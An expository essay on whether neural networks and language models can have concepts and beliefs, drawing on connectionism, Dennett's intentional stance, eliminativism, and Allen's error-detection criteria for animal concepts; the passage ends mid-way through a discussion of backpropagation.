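# When a neural network can be said to have concepts and intentional states

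## What does it mean to say that a neural network has a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Engineers use such networks to recognise faces and, in the form of large language models, to write and converse. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether a network can have concepts, in the way a person has the concept of a tree, and intentional states, which are states about something, such as beliefs and desires. The argument grew out of connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that aims to explain intellectual abilities with these networks, and people still use "connectionist network" for artificial neural networks of any age or size.

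The question remains open for newer systems. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts it at the core of the debate about language models. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which one module forms compact representations from visual experience, which then control how a second module judges pictures. The paper calls these representations concepts. Whether the word has the same meaning here as when applied to a person depends on what having a concept requires.

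### How a connectionist network works

A small neural network might sort photographs into trees and non-trees. Each photograph is a grid of 32 by 32 grey pixels, so the network has 1,024 input units. Each input unit has an activation, a number equal to the brightness of one pixel. Every input unit connects to each of 20 hidden units, and every hidden unit connects to a single output unit. An output near 1 counts as "tree" and an output near 0 as "not a tree".

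Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* gives the usual arithmetic. The influence of unit i on unit u is the activation of i times the weight of the connection from i to u. Unit u adds up all the influences that reach it, and an activation function f turns the sum into u's own activation:

activation of u = f(sum over all i of: activation of i × weight from i to u)

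If f is a step function with a threshold of 0.65, a sum of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a sum of 0.2 gives 0. Many networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead. To sort a photograph, the network only computes these sums and activations. Since all the units compute much the same function, a network that sorts trees differs from one of the same size that sorts faces in its weights. The tree network has 20,500 of them.

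Nobody sets these by hand. A training program starts with random weights and a training set, here a few thousand photographs that people have already labelled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* describes the procedure for a network that sorts faces, and it carries over to trees unchanged. The program puts a photograph on the input units, lets activation run through to the output, and compares the output with the label. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label. In its simplest form, for a connection that runs into the output unit, the calculation is the delta rule:

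change of weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit

Suppose the photograph shows an oak, so the desired output is 1, and the network produces 0.3. A hidden unit has an activation of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight from that unit rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.8, or 0.056, so the same hidden activity will push the output a little higher next time. If the photograph had shown a lamp post, the desired output would have been 0 and the weight would have fallen by 0.024.

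Hidden units are harder to train, because no label gives the right activation for a hidden unit. They are necessary, though, because a network with only an input and an output layer cannot compute even "p or q, but not both", as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986, trains hidden units by calculating how much each one contributed to the total error and changing the weights that lead into it accordingly. After many rounds, typically hundreds of thousands, the network may also sort photographs that were not in the training set.

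The error signal that drives training, desired output minus actual output, comes from outside the network. The training program computes it from a label that a person supplied, and the signal stops when training stops. In a network where activation runs only forward, from input to output, the same photograph then produces the same output every time. If the trained network classifies a lamp post in a photograph as a tree, it will repeat the mistake whenever it is shown that photograph.

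Large language models learn from a different task but in the same basic way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment, and training reduces the penalty for wrong predictions. The known answer is whatever came next in the text, so the error signal is external here too.

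### Distributed representation

A network trained to recognize trees rarely ends up with a single hidden unit that switches on for trees. The standard illustration is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to pronounce English text. When researchers analyzed its hidden units, they found that vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the units, with no single unit for either. This is called distributed representation. It survives the loss of a few units fairly well, and similarities between patterns can reflect similarities between things, so the pattern for an oak may be closer to the pattern for a birch than to the pattern for a lamp post.

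In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky argued that the numbers on individual units stand for fine-grained features, below the level of the concepts that people consciously use to describe the task. One hidden unit in the tree network might respond to a dark vertical edge with speckled texture above it, a feature English has no word for. If the network has a concept of a tree at all, that concept will consist of whole patterns across many units.

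Researchers have found such patterns in language models and describe them as directions in the space of possible internal activity. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one that Anthropic researchers identified in Claude 3 Sonnet and that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was sensitive to the bridge, activating for descriptions in several languages and for pictures. It was also specific, activating most strongly only when the bridge was present and at most weakly for similar bridges. It also had a causal role. When the researchers raised its activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

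A pattern can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A pattern in the tree network could be sensitive to trees but not specific to them, if hedges produced it just as strongly. It could also be both sensitive and specific but have no effect on the output unit. The bridge experiment is good evidence against the view that language models only tally which words follow which. A sceptic can still say that a pattern that tracks the bridge and steers the output is only a useful internal signal. Answering this objection requires an account of what would make such a signal a concept.

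### Intentional states and the work of concepts

*Intentionality* (Colin Allen, 1995) explains that philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something, as a thought can be about Provence, whereas in everyday English the word means "on purpose". Intentional states can be about things that do not exist, as when someone wants to ride a unicorn. They also depend on how the thinker represents the thing. John may believe that Margaret Thatcher lost office without believing that the first female British prime minister did, because he does not know that they are the same person. So what someone believes depends partly on which concepts the belief involves. On the usual view, believing that a tree is blocking the road requires the concept of a tree.

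Carrying information is not enough for aboutness of this kind. Allen gives the example of ridges in the sand of a shallow seabed, whose orientation maps onto the average direction of the waves. An observer can infer the direction of the waves from the ridges, yet there is no reason to think of the seabed as a cognitive device. The hidden units of the tree network carry information about trees, but that alone does not distinguish them from the ridges.

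In the encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, Nicholas Shea (2024) takes a concept to be a mental representation that refers to things in the world and can recur as an element of deliberate, conscious thoughts. Concepts sort things into categories, but sorting alone does not require a concept. For example, English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking. The appeal to conscious thought need not exclude neural networks, because Shea words the psychologists' and philosophers' requirement more leniently. The representation must be of a type that can figure in cognition, and so in conscious deliberation for creatures that can deliberate.

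Many theorists also hold that a thinker must be able to recombine its concepts. Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, someone with the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. The tree network doesn't meet this requirement because it has nothing to combine its output with.

Another criterion is the ability to draw inferences. Robert Brandom (2008) argues in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science* that to describe a thing, and not just label it, one must know what follows from the description. He imagines a wand that lights up when pointed at anything "grivey". Someone using it could learn that cats are grivey and dogs are not, and apply the word without mistakes, yet have no idea what they had found out about cats, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. Likewise, a parrot that squawks "That's red"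 at red things labels them without describing them, since it does not know that red things are coloured or that they cannot be wholly green. On this view, it makes no difference whether a label is learned or innate, so training alone does not make the tree network a describer. Brandom does not much mind if people call mere labels "concepts", provided they do not credit labellers with abilities that only describers have.

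Finally, a concept can be misapplied. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles is wrong about arthritis, which is possible only because the concept refers to inflammation of the joints whatever that person believes. Shea therefore distinguishes the concept, the representation that refers, from conceptions, the information a thinker uses to categorise and draw conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz report two views of where the standard of correctness might come from in a language model. On one, it is enough that other people can assess the model's answers. On the other, the standard comes from function. If training preserved a state because it marked trees, its function is to mark trees, and activating it for a lamp post is an error. On either view the tree network could make mistakes in the full sense, but the lamp post would count as a mistake even if nothing inside the network detected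 the error.

### Discriminating, possessing and attributing

We can make three separate claims about a network: that it can tell trees from other things, that it has the concept of a tree, and that we have good reason to credit it with that concept. Each can be true or false for its own reasons, though it is easy to assume that each follows from the one before.

Discrimination means responding differently to things of one kind and things of other kinds, and a test on new photographs measures it. Allen (2001), in *Cognitive Relatives and Moral Relations*, gives an example of how little it can involve. Many species of ant remove dead nestmates from the nest. They respond to an acid that decomposing bodies give off, and will also carry out scraps of paper or live ants dabbed with it. They sort the dead from the living well enough in normal conditions, but show no sign of a concept of death.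 The tree network might be similar. If most of the tree photographs in the training set happened to have bright sky along the top, weights that respond to bright sky would have kept the error low.

Whether a system has a concept depends on what the system is like. Psychologists have trained pigeons to sort photographs with trees from photographs without them, as the tree network does. Critics object to crediting the pigeons with the concept of a tree, because that concept is tied to those of plant, trunk, root and leaf, which a pigeon may lack. Allen answers that "our concept of a tree" is itself a loose phrase, since people differ a good deal in what they associate with trees. That seems right, within limits. A child who has never heard of xylem can still think about trees, which Shea's distinction explains by saying that the child and a botanist share a concept but have different conceptions.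 The distinction is less helpful for the tree network, which has no conception of trees beyond whatever it has learned from pixels.

Whether we are justified in attributing a concept to a system depends on our evidence, which can mislead us about whether the system has the concept. Similarly, a positive blood test can justify a doctor in diagnosing an infection that the patient doesn't have, and an infected patient can test negative. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that we can reasonably credit a person with the concept of a haiku after hearing an accurate definition, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways and a few good questions rule most of them out. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that no human does, the same answers are much weaker evidence that it has the concept. The same test score may therefore justify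 attributing a concept to a student but not to a network, though this wouldn't show that the network lacks the concept.

### The self-correction condition

The self-correction condition is the proposal that a network has a concept only if it can judge and correct its own uses of that concept, through parts that are integrated and grounded. Judging requires a monitor, a part of the network that assesses whether another part's answer is right. In the tree network, the monitor would have to register the lamp post as a doubtful case without being given a label. Correcting requires that the network can act on the assessment, by changing the answer or by treating lamp posts differently in future. Integration requires that the monitor and the part it judges affect each other, so a separate program that only tallies the network's errors does not count. Grounding requires that the network's internal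 states be about trees in their own right, and not only because a programmer reads an output of 1 as "tree".

These four parts come from different authors. The first two have a clear precedent in research on animals. *Animal Concepts Revisited* (Allen, 1999) proposed going beyond discrimination tests and looking for signs that an animal monitors its own errors. Allen argues that only an internal representation that deserves the name "concept" could explain the ability to detect such errors. The condition makes the converse claim, that anything that cannot correct itself has no concepts. Someone who thinks that a very young child has concepts well before it can catch its own mistakes might accept Allen's claim but reject the converse.

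Behaviourists object to the emphasis on inner parts. On their view, a network that sorts trees, answers questions about them and takes back its errors just as a person would has met every standard we apply to one another, and the wiring of its monitor makes no difference to whether it has the concept. Defenders of the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking combines internal symbols by rules much as grammar combines words, think the condition overlooks the kind of structure that matters. For them a concept is something like a word in that inner language, and a network could correct its own errors without containing one. They point to systematicity, the fact that whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Some connectionists reply that a network can hold "John loves Mary" as a single distributed pattern, with no separate piece for "John", and still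 process it correctly.

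## Why describe a network as believing or wanting anything?

Asking what a network needs in order to have a concept makes sense only if there is some reason to credit networks with beliefs and desires. Anyone with the tree network's 20,500 weights and enough time could calculate each output by arithmetic, without mentioning belief. The best-known reason to mention belief anyway is that it helps us predict what complicated machines will do.

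### Predicting a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. A player taking what he calls the physical stance would apply the laws of physics to the electrical state of the circuits. That would work in principle, and it is the only way to foresee a breakdown, but nobody could finish the calculation. A player taking the design stance would ignore the circuits, study the program and assume that the machine runs it properly. People use the design stance when they predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin, though they don't know what the bell is made of.

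By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, that is, by reasoning from how the programs were designed. A human opponent could still take the intentional stance and ask what the program is trying to achieve, what information it has about the board, and which move would be most rational given both. Anything whose behaviour we can predict this way is an intentional system. The predictions sometimes fail, because a flaw in the program can produce a blunder that no rational player would make. A sensible opponent starts by assuming that the program is rational and lowers this estimate of its rationality as flaws appear.

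At this stage, Dennett's definition of an intentional system did not imply that such a system really has beliefs. Whether we say the computer has beliefs or "belief-analogues", our predictions are the same. We choose a stance for practical reasons, so someone playing against the computer will take the intentional stance towards it, while someone repairing it will take the physical stance.

### From a useful description to a true one

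Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went much further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system the intentional stance predicts reliably, across a wide range of behaviour, is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, believing that it is raining is nothing more than being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

This standard seems to count everything as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that these "beliefs" give us no prediction we did not already have, since we made them up to fit the lectern's behaviour.

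Robert Nozick raised a harder objection by imagining Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict us without mentioning beliefs, as an engineer can predict a simple thermostat. If predictive usefulness makes someone a believer, we would apparently be believers for one another but not for the Martians. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a regularity that exists whether or not anyone uses it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians overlook this if they never group those movements together as orders for shares. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective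 matter.

What does it take for a regularity to be there? Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, borrows a test from information theory. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with some stray dots, the sender can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Suppose that the rule takes 100 bits and that each exception takes 10, which is enough to number any of the 900 dots. Then:

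length of the description = 100 + 10 × number of exceptions

The description takes 300 bits with 20 stray dots, a third of the full list, but with 80 it takes 900 bits and saves nothing, although a better code would tolerate more noise. A truly random picture has no description shorter than the full list. By this test, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

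Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that John Conway devised. The only rule is that at each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours switched on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. In principle, roughly ten trillion of these cells could form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Someone who knew only the rule could calculate its future cell by cell, through hundreds of thousands of ticks, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could guess the next move by thinking about chess. This avoids an enormous amount of calculation, and Dennett thinks we avoid just as much when we predict that a person will duck if we throw a brick.

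On this view, beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity, and they affect what people do. A sign that offers a free lunch will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. The style of the lettering will make less difference than that belief. Dennett also accepts that two observers might interpret the same woman, Ella, in ways that predict her equally well over the years, though with different errors, and still disagree about whether she will decide to kill herself. If their records of prediction favour neither interpretation, he holds that there is no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really hers.

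The argument that the pattern is real is persuasive. The dispute is over whether having beliefs is nothing more than showing this pattern. Someone could agree that describing a system in terms of beliefs states the facts more compactly and still hold that a belief has to be a particular kind of cause inside the believer. Dennett expects anything with rich enough behaviour to need a complicated interior, but his definition of belief does not require any particular interior.

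### The thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) held that it is sometimes correct to credit a machine with beliefs and wants, provided we do so conservatively. His simplest case was a thermostat, which can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. We hardly need to talk this way about a device whose workings we understand, but such cases interested McCarthy because one could work out a theory of belief on them before trying it on people.

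If a bimetallic strip and a switch are enough for belief, saying that a network has beliefs tells us little about it. Dennett accepts the thermostat as an intentional system of the lowest grade and argues that it differs from us only in degree. If it also had an eye that could recognise shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, its states would affect more of its behaviour, but there is no point in these additions at which real belief begins.

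Bennett (1993), who agrees with most of this, gives a better response in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He proposes a "unity condition", which lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only when doing so brings together episodes that have nothing simpler in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one response cover all the cases, so we have no reason to attribute beliefs to it. Another animal stalks, digs and waits in response to quite different sights and smells, and these episodes share only that each is a way of getting food. The explanation "it wants food and thinks this will get it" captures this shared feature, which a list of triggers would leave out. The thermostat, with one kind of input and one switch, fails the test. Bennett regards the condition as a matter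 of degree, but some things don't meet it at all. His proposal keeps Dennett's objective patterns while setting a stricter standard for belief.

### An argument from the inside of a network

None of this depends much on how a machine works inside, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that the inner workings matter a great deal. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that there are none, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. They concluded that eliminativism is true if human memory works like a certain kind of connectionist network, but they did not argue that memory does work that way.

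According to "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology", folk psychology takes for granted that a belief is a separate state, has a content, and can be a cause. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is shut at this time of year and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would tell him that the butler, who claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the morning train, is lying. When Clouseau draws this conclusion, we assume that there is an answer to which belief led him to it, and that the belief about the train may have played no part.

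Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sentences as strings of ones and zeros, eight digits for the animal and eight for the rest, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have scales", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It had learned more than a list of sentences, because it also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

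Network A has 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a fixed number added to a unit's sum). Many of them affect every answer, and each helps to store many sentences, so no part of the network represents only the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief, rather than another, contributed to a particular answer. Folk psychology assumes that this kind of question does make sense in Clouseau's case.

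They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of computer model, which stores each sentence separately, we could point to the added sentence. But Networks A and B differ in many places, and no group of differences corresponds to the new sentence. Both networks have stored the information that dogs have fur, yet they share no feature of their weights and units that would make "believes that dogs have fur" a scientific category.

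The comparison with Network B is less telling than it looks, because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sentences can also end up with quite different weights. The point about Network A on its own is stronger, and Ramsey and colleagues defend it well. They argue that the belief can't be the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the sentence comes in, because that pattern vanishes with the next input, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. They also argue that it can't be the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be at work while another is idle. They concede that a hidden code with a separate entry for each sentence would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one.

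### Does everyday psychology care about the wiring?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that folk psychology treats beliefs as more or less separate inner causes, but denies that a stored sentence must lack effects just because no separate part of the network stores it. A state can spread over the whole network and still be a cause. Something that counts as a single item in one science also need not count as a single item in the science below it. Egan's example is the sickle-cell gene, which plays a distinct role in genetics, although Egan suggests that the chemical structure that realises it may be nothing special to a biochemist. The example is a poor one, since biochemists can trace the disease to one changed letter of DNA, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Egan also cites work by Forster and Saidel on a very simple network that stores its information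 in a distributed way but still allows a single representation to be added or deleted.

According to Egan, folk psychology claims very little about the inside of the head. Six-year-olds can already explain people's behaviour by what they believe and want, but they show no sign of having a view about how the brain stores beliefs, and their explanations would work just as well if beliefs were stored in a soul. Everyday practice does require that the behaviour come from the subject's own states. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control, it might behave exactly as a person does, and we could predict it well by attributing beliefs to it, but it might have no beliefs at all. Dennett thinks successful prediction settles whether a system has beliefs, while Egan considers it very good evidence, which further facts could still overturn.

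The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, reaches a similar conclusion by giving up the search for inner parts that match beliefs. We use sentences to describe protein folding and cooking without supposing that there are sentences inside proteins or pans, so describing people's minds with sentences does not commit us to sentences in the head. Clark discusses a network that tells echoes of mines from echoes of rocks. It is too limited to really believe that something is a mine, but a conventional program that did only this sorting would be just as limited. A much larger system might talk about mines, avoid them and recognise them in several ways, using many networks that each handle some odd fragment of the task. Clark would say that this system knows about mines, even though nothing inside it corresponds to that knowledge by itself, because he takes statements about beliefs to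 describe the skills of the whole creature.

Clark's reply has more trouble with the Clouseau example than Egan's does. If a belief is a matter of the whole system's skills, it is unclear what it would mean for the belief about the hotel, and not the one about the train, to have led to the conclusion. Egan leaves room for an answer in terms of the current activity of the hidden units, but does not work one out. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, holds instead that folk psychology expects less separateness than the examples suggest, because everyday beliefs depend on one another to a moderate degree and are separate only up to a point. Ramsey and colleagues have shown that some networks lack tidy inner beliefs, but not that such networks believe nothing.

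### Language models

As of 2026, people take the intentional stance towards language models every day. A programmer who asks a model to repair some software may say that it thinks the fault is in the date format and wants the tests to pass, and will expect it to open the file that handles dates. Nobody could work out that prediction by hand from the model's billions of weights. Unlike the prediction about the lectern, it could easily have turned out false. By Dennett's definition, a model that we can predict like this over a wide range of tasks is a believer. It arguably meets Bennett's condition too, because it may read a file, run the program or ask the user a question, and these steps belong together because each is a way of finding the fault.

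The inside of a language model also looks more orderly than Network A. The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge that Beckmann and Queloz discussed in 2025 has its own content and effects, and researchers could strengthen it separately. That is part of what Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted anyone would find. But the pattern is for a bridge, not for a belief such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and in the example of Henry's nap, he has to lose exactly one belief.

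The main difficulty is that a model's apparent beliefs change with the context. A model will say no if it is asked in the ordinary way whether the Earth is flat, but it may say yes and argue the case if it is asked to play a member of a flat-Earth society. The weights are the same in both conversations, which can take place at the same moment. Smaller changes, such as the wording of a question or an opinion the user has revealed, can also alter an answer. A person usually continues to believe that the Earth is round regardless of who they are talking to.

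A defender of the attribution can compare the model to an actor. Someone who plays Macbeth does not come to believe the witches' prophecy, and perhaps the model believes all along that the Earth is round and wants to play the part it has been given. If so, it should assume a round Earth as soon as the user drops the game and asks for help planning a flight, which can be tested. But we know what actors believe from how they behave when they are not performing. A model's usual helpful manner is also a product of training, and a prompt can displace it, so it is not obvious that the model has stopped playing a part when it helps with the flight.

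Another defence is to credit the beliefs to the character in a single conversation instead of to the model. The character's pattern of behaviour is often steady enough to support predictions, but its beliefs end when the conversation does, unlike the belief about kangaroos. One could also treat the model like Ella and say that where two interpretations predict equally well, there is no further fact about what it believes.

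A critic can use the test for real patterns against all these proposals, but I think this fails as an argument against belief talk. The critic's description, "It continues the text as the apparent speaker would", covers both the round-Earth answer and the flat-Earth answer in fewer words than any list of beliefs. However, to work out how a flat-Earther would continue the text, we have to work out what a flat-Earther believes.

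 It does succeed in moving the beliefs from the model to the role.

Most of what we know about a model's beliefs comes from what it writes, but Dennett warned long ago that language forces people to state their convictions more sharply than they hold them. A yes-or-no question gets a yes or a no even when there was no settled view to report. The intentional stance also assumes rationality, so that anyone who can define a haiku should be able to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* warns against making that inference about models. Attributions are therefore better supported when they concern a task the model is carrying out, where it acts on what it supposedly believes, than when they concern its opinions.

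### A tree or a leafy texture?

Suppose the tree network classifies every photograph in a test correctly. "The network takes this for a tree" then predicts every output. If all the trees in the test are in leaf and nothing else is, "the network takes this for a leafy texture" also predicts every output. The two descriptions are equally short and accurate, so on that evidence the intentional stance gives no reason to prefer the first.

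More photographs, such as one of a bare oak in January and one of wallpaper printed with leaves, would help distinguish a response to trees from a response to leafy texture. Bennett illustrates a rule for such cases with a monkey's alarm call. The monkey may have wanted its companions to believe that a leopard was near, or it may only have wanted them to climb a tree. We are entitled to the richer explanation only if its calls also fit situations in which the companions would use the information about the leopard in some other way. Likewise, if a single kind of visual stimulus accounts for all of the network's outputs, we are not entitled to mention trees when we describe it.

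If a network accepted the oak and rejected the wallpaper, that would rule out one rival description, but others would remain. Even a long run of successes would not settle whether the network has the concept. Dennett himself says that the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so the most we can say is that the thermostat believes something or other is too high or too low. Dennett proposes adding connections to the world until hardly any other interpretation fits, but he doesn't say when the system acquires the concept. Egan thinks that folk psychology gives no account of what mastering a concept involves, and leaves that question to cognitive science.

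Another network, though, might classify the wallpaper as a tree, then withdraw that answer after detecting that the leaves repeat every half metre and have no branches behind them. That network treats leafy texture as evidence of a tree that can be misleading. The original tree network does not distinguish between the texture and the tree. The intentional stance does not require it to, but a stricter condition on having the concept could.

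## Why should noticing one's own mistakes matter for having a concept?

The suggestion that having a concept, unlike being good at sorting, requires the ability to notice one's own mistakes comes from research on animals and arose partly from a doubt about pigeons.

In 1976, Richard Herrnstein and two colleagues tested whether pigeons could pick out photographs of trees. They included distant trees, parts of trees, and things that resemble trees, such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons sorted these pictures well, though no simple visual feature was common to all the tree pictures. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser (1991) disagreed with researchers who took this to show that pigeons have concepts. They imagine a person who learns to pick out distributors, a part of older car engines, purely by their shape. This person sorts engine parts well without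 having the concept of a distributor. Someone who knows what distributors do could also recognize one with an unfamiliar shape, and perhaps reject a dummy with the usual shape.

Allen and Hauser therefore distinguish recognising an X from recognising something as an X. An animal can recognise Xs if it can sort them from other things, using any cue that works. To recognise something as an X, it needs a representation of X that is separate from the perceptual features it uses to pick Xs out. The ants carry out anything that smells of the right acid, so they recognise dead nestmates but do not recognise them as dead.

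People use many signs of death, and they can change their minds about which signs to trust. Since the arrival of resuscitation, a missing pulse is still evidence that someone has died, but it no longer proves it. Someone who has mistaken a heavily drugged person for a corpse will probably be more careful next time. That caution makes sense only for someone who distinguishes being dead from looking dead.

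### Allen's three criteria

In 1999 Allen made this ability the centre of a test for attributing concepts to animals. We may reasonably credit an organism with a concept of X, on this proposal, whenever it:

1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of the errors it makes in doing so;
3. can learn to discriminate Xs better because it detects such errors.

Because of the word "some", an animal can pass the test even if it misses many trees and overlooks most of its mistakes. It can also pass for trees and fail for water, since the test applies to one concept at a time.

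Allen gives error detection so much weight because it requires a representation detached from current perception, which Allen thinks deserves to be called a concept. Suppose a monkey mistakes a spotted bush for a leopard. Its perceptual state is of the kind that leopards usually cause. If the monkey had only perception, nothing would conflict with that state, and the monkey could not register it as mistaken. To detect the mistake, it needs an internal standard to compare with its perception, and that standard has to represent how things are regardless of how they look at that moment.

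The weakest step in this argument is the inference that the monkey noticed an error. When the monkey comes closer, it gets a new perception, which may simply trigger a different response, as happens with an automatic door when someone walks away. The third criterion helps distinguish the two cases, because if the monkey becomes more careful about spotted bushes afterwards, the later look has affected how it treats the earlier kind of evidence, which never happens with an automatic door. Allen claims that only a concept-like representation could explain error detection, but that is too strong while simpler explanations, such as learned associations between cues and rewards, remain open.

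### Telling content from reality

Four years earlier, Allen had suggested a broader version of the idea that covered intentional states in general. In this version, a representation is intentional if the system that uses it can distinguish the representation's content from reality. A thermostat cannot do this. The tension of its metal coil normally matches the temperature of the room and switches the furnace on and off. If someone stretches the coil by hand, the tension no longer matches the temperature, but the thermostat still switches the furnace as though it did, because it cannot distinguish a change in the room's temperature from a hand pulling on the coil.

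People can often make this kind of distinction. A stick half under water looks bent, and we can run a finger along it to find out whether it is. Allen points out that we check one sense against another, and later perceptions against earlier ones from the same sense. He infers that the brain builds a model of the world and tests its perceptions against the model.

Allen was partly answering the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a program is never enough for intentionality. Searle held that a system must have some awareness of the causal relation between a symbol and what it refers to. He rejected every behavioural test, so no observation of a computer could have changed his mind. Allen suggests that we credit one another with such awareness partly because people sometimes doubt their own perceptions, and that researchers can look for the same doubt in animals and try to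 build it into machines.

His example is an experiment in which Keddy-Hector and colleagues put low-ranking male vervet monkeys in a cage with an infant. The males were less aggressive towards the infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind sheet metal or a one-way mirror. But she could see them through the mirror, and when the mothers were later released, their aggression towards the males depended on what they had seen. After a few such experiences, males in the cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. This suggests that they distinguished between appearing to be unwatched and being unwatched.

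Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and he heard the detail about the males inspecting the mirror in conversation. The males may also have learned only that mirrors come before attacks, which would make them wary of mirrors without thinking about who was watching. A better experiment would first let a male look through the mirror from the mother's side, without any attack. If he then treated the infant better in front of a mirror than a male without that experience did, that would be evidence against the simpler explanation.

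### How to test for self-correction

Allen and Hauser had already described two thought experiments on whether animals have a concept of death. In the first, researchers wait until an infant vervet dies, then play a recording of its distress call from a hidden speaker. Vervet mothers recognise their infants' calls. If the mother looks towards the speaker as she did when the infant was alive, that is no evidence of a concept. If she starts searching, she may believe the infant is nearby. If she ignores the call, she may have understood that the infant will never return, because a mother whose infant was only missing would benefit from looking for it. But she may also not have heard the call.

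The second experiment is closer to what the criteria require. Researchers give one animal a drug that makes it unconscious and depresses its vital signs. Its companions react as they would to a corpse, and then it wakes up. Later the researchers drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions react as before, they have not distinguished death from its signs. If they withhold the reaction in both later trials but still show it toward an animal they have seen killed, that would be strong evidence that they have a concept of death. If they withhold it only with the first animal, the result is hard to interpret, because they might have concluded that this companion fakes death.

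This design keeps the perceptual signs the same while the animal's response changes, so a new stimulus can't explain the change. Ethical concerns would make it hard to carry out, and Allen and Hauser say that nobody could do it with young children.

Observations in the wild are less well controlled. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and young ones sometimes call at the wrong animal but improve with time. This improvement alone would not show that they can detect their own errors, although it seems at first to satisfy all three criteria. If a young monkey gives the eagle call for a harmless bird, and the adults glance up and go back to feeding, their reaction shows it that the call was wrong. It may then have learned from the adults in much the way that the tree network learns from labels.

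### Does the tree network pass?

The tree network meets the first criterion. It sorts photographs that were not in its training set, and it may well do so more reliably than a pigeon.

The network fails the second condition. During training, only the training program has the label, so no unit in the network can compare an answer with it. After training, nothing makes the comparison, and the mistake about the lamp post remains.

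Backpropagation might seem to bring the error inside. As LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* explains, the error of a hidden unit is the sum of the weighted errors coming back to it from the output units:

error of hidden unit = sum over output units of: weight to output unit × error of output unit

The tree network has only one output unit. If the weight from a hidden unit to it is 0.5, then an output error of 0.7 gives that hidden unit an error of 0.35, which the full rule then adjusts for the slope of the unit's activation function. Each hidden unit gets its own error this way, calculated using the network's own weights. But the training program does this calculation, in order to change the weights. The errors are not activations, and they don't affect how the network classifies the current photograph. Engineers could build extra connections to carry the errors backwards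 through the network itself, but the output error would still depend on a label that someone else supplied.

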